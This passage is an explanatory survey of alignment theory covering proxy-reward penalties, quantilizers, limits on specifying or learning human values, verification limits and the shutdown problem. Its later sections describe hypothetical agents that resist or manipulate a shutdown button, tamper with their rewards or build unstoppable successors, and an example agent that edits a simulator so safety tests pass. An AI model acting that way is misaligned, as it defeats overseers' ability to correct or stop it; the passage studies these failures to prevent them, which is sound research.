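Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. To calculate it, we divide how often the new policy visits each situation and takes each action there by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.25. If the designer pushes the proxy gain to 1.1 and χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.125, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

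The χ² penalty is much harsher than KL on behaviour that was very rare before, because it depends on the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the example with rewards of one million, the new policy makes some answers a billion times more likely, raising their total probability to 0.1%. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, but χ² is about one million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often policies reach each situation, not just how they act once there. Small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. They prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs. The distinction would matter for an agent that takes many steps, but it doesn't for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

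The table shows median true rewards from three of their five environments, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

For glucose, the usual KL penalty prevented disaster but didn't improve on the base policy, while the χ² penalty came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. In RLHF, the gap between the two penalties was small compared with the variation between runs. In a fourth environment, a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visits did best. These figures are for the best strength of each type of penalty. A designer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, such as from an estimate of *r*.

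The theorem applies only if the new policy avoids situations that the base policy never reaches. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, but a designer who knows *r* can check whether the right-hand side is above zero. If it is, true reward must have risen.

### Choosing at random from the best

A *quantilizer* gives a guarantee without any estimate of correlation or angle. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With *q* at 0.01, it picks from the top-scoring 1% of what the base policy would do.

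A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy. It therefore raises the expected value of any non-negative cost by at most a factor of 1/*q*, even if the designer never thought of that cost. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. A KL limit gives no comparable protection, because a policy within 0.02 nats of the base could make some answers a billion times more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling does bound the increase, since choosing the best of 100 samples makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely.

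The guarantee depends on the base policy being safe enough. If 2% of its plans are disastrous, the top 1% could consist entirely of disasters. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with *q* at 0.01, a sequence of ten actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the designer then needs a base policy that produces good plans at least occasionally.

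*when to use quantilization* explains that the original setting assumes that the effects a proxy leaves out are never positive. Under that assumption, quantilizing gives the best possible lower bound on true value. The assumption fails if the base policy does good that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose 5% of a hospital's usual plans save lives in a way that the proxy ignores. The top 1% by proxy score might include none of these plans, and the limit on harm would not cover that loss.

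A smaller *q* gives a higher proxy score but a weaker limit on harm, and the theorem doesn't determine how small *q* should be. The first table in this section also applies to quantilizers, since each row keeps a top fraction of the options. With normally distributed error, true value kept rising as *q* fell to one in a million, but with heavy-tailed error it was highest when *q* was about a tenth.

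## Finding out how much of the target can be specified, learned or checked

A penalty or stopping rule limits the damage from an error in the proxy but doesn't remove it. A designer could instead try to shrink the error by writing down more of what people want or by having the system learn it from their behaviour. If that fails, the designer could check before deployment that the system will never do certain things. Theorists have proved limits on all three approaches, and how much each limit matters in practice depends on a quantity or assumption that the proof takes as given.

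### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer has to tell a very capable agent about people's preferences before it is safe to let the agent optimise. They study what they call *consequentialist* objectives, which rank outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they match a human's. The designer specifies a proxy objective once, in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

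Their definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the true objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The robot is useless but does little harm, because serious damage takes skill.

An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about the environment or the true objective, but the agent pursuing it is highly skilled. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximises a score that an untrained network computes from the robot's camera images. The robot would rearrange the world to produce whichever images score highest, and the result would probably look nothing like today's world.

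Marklund and colleagues assume that most possible outcomes have a value close to 0 for people, on a scale from −1 to 1. Optimising an uninformed reward function therefore yields a value near 0, while an uninformed policy leaves the world roughly as it is and does much better. They call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between these two values. A catastrophe in this sense is a result well below what an uninformed policy would achieve, and it need not mean extinction.

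Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true objective:

bits ≥ D(threshold, baseline) / attainability.

The baseline is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, the first landing heads with probability equal to the threshold and the second with probability equal to the baseline. An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

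With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

If the attainability is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
| 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
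| 1 in a quadrillion | 291 terabytes |

The baseline matters much less. Making it 10,000 times smaller raises D only from 2.33 to about 9 bits. Whether a safe objective requires prohibitively many bits therefore depends mainly on how small the attainability is.

Even a small file can take many human judgements to produce. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits would take at least 2.33 million comparisons. That is about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiment, so collecting them would be expensive but feasible.

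### Why the costs add up

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy model. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and only one in a million is attainable, but the designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable. This is like sorting all the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

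The agent's choice is safe half the time only if the proxy's top outcome is safe in about half of the groups. If the proxy were built without any information about which outcomes are safe, its top outcome would be safe in 1% of groups. Raising that to 50% requires at least 2.33 bits of information per group. What the designer specifies about one group doesn't help with any other, so the million groups together require at least 2.33 million bits.

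If the designer could wait until the agent had found out which group was attainable, they would need to send only the 2.33 bits for that group. Marklund and colleagues suggest a practical version of this, in which the proxy keeps changing after deployment. The designer could correct the agent while watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and gather more evidence of people's preferences from its surroundings. They leave to later work the question of when this would avert a catastrophe. The approach also requires an agent that lets people change its objective.

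### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who finds out can penalise this behaviour. If rewards were independent, a penalty for editing the simulator on Monday would give no information about the reward for editing it on Tuesday.

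They therefore extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward and rewards are independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that a capable agent could reach some outcome in the cluster. They argue that this chance is about as small as it was for a single outcome. They assume that the result of each action is certain and that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all out of reach.

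The bound depends heavily on that second assumption. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to less than 4.

The second picture seems more accurate for an electricity grid. An agent could hardly ever produce one exact log of everything that happens next year, because the log depends on what thousands of people type. But those details have little effect on whether the agent could bring about some year without a serious blackout. Since the formula uses the most attainable cluster, the bound would be tiny if even one cluster were nearly always attainable. That might be true of the cluster in which the agent switches itself off and leaves the grid as it was.

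The theorem then no longer proves that safe objectives are hard to specify, though they may still be. Broad clusters may also contain outcomes that differ greatly in value. An agent could achieve a year without blackouts by preventing most people from using electricity, and a capable agent might well find that option. The clusters have to be narrow enough for people to be nearly indifferent between the outcomes in each one, and nobody knows how narrow that is.

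Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for the grid. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, singling out a safe one takes less than 7 bits. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

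The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, because human tastes developed in the same world the agent will act in.

### Goldilocks' Law

A little information can still be useful if the agent is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. Their weakened agent maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies, much like the regularised training of language models. The optimisation pressure λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. They prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better result than any uninformed policy. This requires only that the best uninformed policies might differ in true value.

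Suppose there are 1,000 policies that look equally good in advance. 500 lead to an outcome with a true value of 0.6, 499 lead to one with a true value of 0.4, and the last leads to a disaster with a true value of −1. The proxy gives these outcomes rewards of 1, 0 and 3, so it puts the two ordinary outcomes in the right order but ranks the disaster above both.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
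|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 97.8% | −0.96 |

Gentle pressure helps because the agent mostly shifts from the worse ordinary outcome to the better one, but strong pressure concentrates nearly all the probability on the disaster. The law guarantees that a suitable λ exists for a well-chosen proxy, but it provides no method for finding that λ or for checking whether a designer's existing proxy is suitable. In this example, a designer who set λ at 2 would do worse than one who didn't optimise at all.

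Developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed weights, which doesn't explicitly maximise a reward while people are using it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might behave as if it did, so their theorem doesn't settle whether current systems are safe.

### Agreeing on many objectives at once

The results so far assume one designer with one true objective. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective differ by no more than ε.

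Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε).

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. It contains a logarithm because it takes about log₂(1/ε) bits to convey a number between 0 and 1 to within ε.

If we ignore the constant of proportionality, five agents who want to agree on ten objectives to within 0.01 need about 1,700 bits, and with a thousand objectives they need about 21 kilobytes. Neither amount is a serious obstacle. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is astronomical, which could happen if people needed a separate objective for each state of the world. A situation with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable,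 but the theorem doesn't establish how many separate objectives human values amount to.

Under further assumptions, the number of states matters even when there are few objectives. Nayebi considers agents that change their beliefs only gradually with each bit they receive, and that first use a particular procedure to settle on common starting beliefs. In the worst case, the amount they must communicate includes a term proportional to the number of states multiplied by the initial distance between their beliefs.

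Agents with limited computing power must also learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they may need around a million samples to detect the disagreement. Nayebi constructs tasks in which the crucial event is so rare that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states, and he infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". The proof shows that such tasks exist for every sampling method of the kind he considers, but not that every large task is one of them. He recommends keeping the set of objectives small and, because uniform coverage is infeasible, concentrating tests on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

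In one example, he calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps to agree roughly on a single objective, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so a better protocol might need far fewer.

Agreement in this sense also isn't enough for alignment, because an AI system could agree almost exactly with people about how harmful an action would be and still take it.

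### Four explanations of the same behaviour

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might work it out by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. But people make mistakes, so a learner has to separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

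They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. Suppose a robot watches Ana, who puts sugar in her coffee most mornings but sometimes puts in salt when she is in a hurry. Even if the robot has watched for so long that it can predict what she will do in any situation, at least four explanations fit her behavior.

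| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Sweet coffee | Sensibly, but carelessly when rushed |
| To do exactly what she does, salt included | Perfectly |
| To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but they have very different implications for what a helpful robot should do. If the first is right, the robot should pass her the sugar. If the second is right, it should pass her the salt on rushed mornings. If the third is right, it should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do, and if the fourth is right, nothing it does matters to her.

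Any reward function fits Ana's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always does what she does. Watching her for longer won't help, since the robot already predicts her perfectly. This problem is worse than some previously known ambiguities in IRL, such as positive scaling of the reward, which leaves the person's preferences unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly the robot could do because of this ignorance. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy and any reward function. Suppose the robot can either bring coffee or pour it away, and one of these is worth 1 to Ana and the other −1. If it always brings coffee, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever Ana prefers, and no policy can guarantee less.

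### Why simplicity does not pick out the right one

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this preference as a simplicity prior, which favours short programs, and argue that it doesn't help to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour.

We can compute Ana's policy from any explanation of her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each of the last three explanations in the table from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the second one, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. These three explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

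The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

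The sensible explanation also has a negated version, in which Ana wants the opposite of sweet coffee and her planner reverses every preference. It differs from the original by only two minus signs, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat the two explanations as equally simple for practical purposes.

The programming language determines whether the sensible explanation or its mirror image needs the two minus signs. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise costs, a program that minimises Ana's costs is as natural as one that maximises her rewards is in other languages. Her behaviour doesn't reveal whether she dislikes the quantity she drives down or likes it and perversely avoids it. This weakens the objection that small differences in length matter a great deal under such a prior. If the minus signs took 10 bits, the mirror image would get only about a thousandth of the weight. The objection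 has more force against the other simple explanations, because their advantage depends on a conjecture about the length of the sensible one.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as an error. A robot could assume that people usually move towards what they want, which rules out both the perfectly perverse Ana and the mirror image. It could also treat Ana's annoyed face after a sip of salty coffee as a sign that she made a mistake. But her expression is also behaviour, so it would help the robot only if the robot already assumed something about what annoyance means.

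The most common approach is to assume a particular planner, usually some form of *noisy rationality*, in which a person picks better options more often than worse ones. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value, where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 1 and coffee is worth 1 more than tea, the person chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time. A learner that assumes this model and this β can calculate the difference in value from that percentage.

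Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a learner who uses the correct Boltzmann-rational model and knows the person's policy will infer a reward function that ranks all policies as the true one does. The two reward functions can differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, neither of which changes the ranking.

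A person's preferences are harder to learn if they never make mistakes. If someone always chooses coffee, we can tell that it is their favourite, but not whether they prefer tea to nothing. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often but occasionally chooses the others. We can therefore infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it.

The remaining ambiguity can still cause trouble if the environment changes. While the kitchen door jams half the time, a reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 either way. Once someone repairs the door, the kitchen is worth 1 under the first reward but only 0.5 under the second. A robot that could instead go to a dock worth 0.8 would need to know which reward is correct. In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing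 that a learner can reduce this kind of ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. This works only if the model of the person is right, so it doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the learned reward function. Skalse and Abate define a model as robust to a given error if the learned reward function is certain to stay within a chosen distance of the true one, as measured by a STARC metric. Their analysis suggests that in inverse reinforcement learning, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function.

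A robot that assumes the wrong discount rate can get a person's preference backwards. Suppose Ana can have a snack now, which is worth 1 to her, or a meal one step later, which is worth 1.5. Her discount rate is 0.5, so she values the later meal at 0.75 and usually takes the snack. A robot that knows the snack is worth 1 correctly infers the 0.75 from how often she chooses each option. But it assumes her discount rate is 0.9, so it concludes that a meal now would be worth 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. When it can serve either one immediately, it brings the snack, although she would rather have the meal.

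People depart from the standard models in known ways. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL methods assume people discount later rewards at a constant rate, whereas behavioural research suggests that the rate falls as the delay grows. Most methods also assume that people are neutral about risk, which they often aren't. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward function, and the errors shrank as the model became more realistic.

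A learner could also try to learn the model of behaviour from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the model and the reward function in separate steps. Learning both together from a single stream of behaviour brings back the impossibility result, unless the learner starts with some assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is promising to start by assuming noisy rationality and then adjust the planner to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

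The size of the remaining error is also a poor guide to whether learning has succeeded. Suppose coffee is worth 0.001 and tea 0, while the learned values are 0 and 0.001. Each learned value is off by only 0.001, yet the robot will bring the wrong drink every time. Skalse and Abate use a similar example to explain why they don't just measure the numerical gap between two reward functions.

A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still be badly wrong about a rare answer. If it is right about every answer except one that makes up a millionth of the data, and overrates that one by 10, its average error is only 0.00001. A system that optimises the model's score and finds that answer will give it every time.

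### What no checker can do

A developer who can't be sure what a system has learned might still hope to prove that it will never do certain things. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how general a method for proving this can be. For any *non-trivial* property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

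A property like "never presses the red button" shows why. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for it. For any program P that doesn't itself press the button, we could write an agent that runs P and then presses the button. The agent presses the button exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the *halting problem*.

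In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi applies the same reasoning to an agent that attackers may have rewritten. No algorithm can decide, for every combination of agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating a given safety requirement. He also proves that the problem remains undecidable when agents can consult the results of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems.

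### What developers can still prove

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements makes checking possible. For example, a checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It would never approve a dangerous program, but it would reject some safe ones. Many programming languages already come with checkers like this, which reject any program they can't prove free of certain errors.

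The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is "print 0" never presses a button. A developer who designs a system so that a proof is possible doesn't need a method that works for every system. Nayebi considers arbitrary programs because an attacker who rewrites the system isn't bound by the developer's design.

Restricting the class of programs can remove the obstacle of undecidability completely. A neural network that processes a prompt of limited length in a fixed number of steps always finishes, and there are only finitely many such prompts, so in principle a developer could check its response to every one. In practice there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Rice's theorem applies again to an agent that can run for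 an unlimited time and use unlimited external memory.

Nayebi lists three ways to proceed: restrict the agents to a class that a checker can handle, accept guarantees that are only probable, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He also proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps. He states that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within those steps, without revealing private details of the system.

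No one should expect an efficient test that can always tell whether an agent's probability of misbehaving is zero. Suppose an agent guesses values at random for the variables in a logical formula and misbehaves only if its guess makes the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. An efficient test for zero probability would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

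Testing can, however, put an upper bound on how often an agent misbehaves. If 3,000 independent runs reveal no violation, a developer can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests and to runs of the same length.

Checking a system, by proof or by testing, also requires an exact statement of what it must not do. Stating "Never leave people worse off" exactly would require a full account of human values, which designers find hard to specify or learn. "Do not disable the off switch in the next thousand steps" is much easier to state exactly, and Nayebi proposes giving agents a small set of objectives centred on accepting shutdown.

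## Building an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its goal

An agent instructed not to disable its off switch may still have reasons to get round the instruction. A more thorough solution is to give the agent an objective that creates no such reasons, whatever else it wants. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. Such an agent doesn't deceive its programmers, and it repairs or at least reports any broken safety measure.

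Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so they study an agent with a shutdown button and look for an objective that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
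5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A machine that never does anything meets the first four requirements, so the difficulty comes from adding the fifth. The ordinary goal is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they need the shutdown button because that attempt may be wrong.

### What the agent would pay to control the button

Suppose there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody does and 4 if somebody does, so its expected utility is 7. Preventing a press would give it 10, so it will give up as much as 3 units of utility to prevent one. If the programmers respond by making shutdown worth 12, leaving the button alone is worth 11 and causing a press is worth 12. The agent will now give up as much as 1 unit to get itself shut down. If it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful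 so that people press it.

Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. In their model, interfering with the button makes the agent's ordinary work go worse, which matters to the agent only if nobody presses the button. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, or 9 if the agent interferes, and interfering can lower the chance of a press from 1/2 to 1/4 or raise it to 3/4. The agent then tries to prevent a press if shutdown is worth less than 7, and to cause one if shutdown is worth more than 11. Between these values it leaves the button alone. If interfering reduces the value of the work by only 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1. To remove both motives however small the reduction is, shutdown must be worth exactly as much as ordinary work.

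Setting the values of shutdown and ordinary work equal once isn't enough, because the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, ordinary work becomes worth more to it than shutdown, and it again has a reason to protect itself from being shut down.

A designer could instead add penalties for blocking the button or deceiving people. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, so it would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

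### Compensating the agent for being shut down

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody is sure of and a person with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong explores making it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

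correction = expected ordinary utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone does.

In the first example, the correction is 10 − 4, or 6. If a lottery win raises the value of ordinary work to 100, the correction rises to 96. The agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the probability. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can't alter the correction, so it does whatever the shutdown utility function ranks highest, which is to shut down.

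Until then, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which causes two faults. The first is that it may build machines that don't stop on command. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and adding a stop feature would lower its ordinary utility by 0.01, while leaving the feature out would make a shutdown 1,000 worse. The agent leaves it out, because the correction adds back the full 1,000 plus the 0.01 it gained by omitting the feature.

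The correction subtracts the value of shutdown, so it grows as shutdown gets worse. An online article also called *utility indifference* describes a similar correction and says that correction is now believed to be flawed. The article gives the general rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

The other fault is that the agent tries to manage the news. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction makes being shut down worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

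Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the second fault. The first seems harder to them because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. Keeping the machines obedient takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its ordinary goal, and the requirements don't specify how much it should spend.

### When a preference leads to interference

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) shows that a similar difficulty arises under weaker conditions on the agent's preferences, which don't require a utility function.

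In the setting for the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
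- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the first.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where it stays unpressed, and try to get it pressed if it prefers the other outcome. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent is then choosing among three gambles over the same two outcomes. If it prefers to keep running, trying to prevent a press gives it the best chance of doing so.

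An agent could avoid this problem by having no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows how rarely this can happen if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent. For example, an agent might have a short or a long run and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, it can be indifferent about at most 6, so it has a preference in at least 30.

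### Why patience makes this worse

Interfering with the button usually takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. Thornley's third theorem concerns how much it would give up.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a reasonably useful agent should. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow morning and spending tomorrow finding nothing before shutting down. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and shutting down tomorrow morning. It would therefore give up today's 50 facts to keep running tomorrow.

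With a constant discount rate γ per day, this agent would give up as many as 101γ facts. That is about 10 facts at γ = 0.1, 50 at γ = 0.5 and 91 at γ = 0.9. A more patient agent can do more long-term work, but it will also give up more to control the button.

The general theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences between two options that don't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown happens. The proof compares a run that continues with one that shutdown cuts short. If the agent prefers to continue or is indifferent, patience means that it would like some other continuing run better still, one in which it gives up something early for a larger gain later. By transitivity, it also prefers this run to the one cut short, so it would make that sacrifice to avoid shutdown. If the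 agent prefers shutdown, it would similarly give up an early gain to be shut down rather than continue with a worse run.

The theorem shows how much an agent would give up to control the shutdown button, but not whether giving up that much would let it succeed. Thornley thinks that training impatient agents could help, provided people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agents would make. That becomes harder as developers make agents more useful over long periods.

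Developers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate the third condition of the first theorem. But an agent trained not to block a person's path to the button could still mislead that person, make threats or build a decoy button. Thornley argues that nobody can yet tell whether such training has produced a general aversion to interfering or only aversions to specific kinds of interference. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

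### What one reward function cannot do

Nayebi proves a no-go result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. It covers finite Markov decision processes, including ones where the agent can't see the full state, that have three features:

- an off action, after which the agent gets a reward of 0 forever;
- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward;
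- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function scores above 0.

No single reward function meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this class. Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering gives a reward of 2.1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The total discounted reward is then 21 for tampering, at most 10 for honest work and 0 for shutdown, so the agent tampers. Nayebi also constructs an environment where the agent can reach a very valuable resource only by passing through a catastrophe, and the optimal policy does so.

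The theorem does not rule out that a particular reward function could make an agent corrigible in a particular environment. It also fixes the reward after shutdown at 0, so it does not cover agents that are compensated for shutdown, as in utility indifference. Finally, it assumes that the agent values the rewards it would get after tampering as much as genuine ones. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function might see no benefit in tampering.

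### Giving obedience more weight than the task

Nayebi's own design drops the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interference for its own sake. It extends the off-switch game, so the agent can wait for a human's decision before it acts. The agent's objective has five parts, in order of weight:

1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
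4. avoiding side effects that change which other goals are achievable;
5. doing the task.

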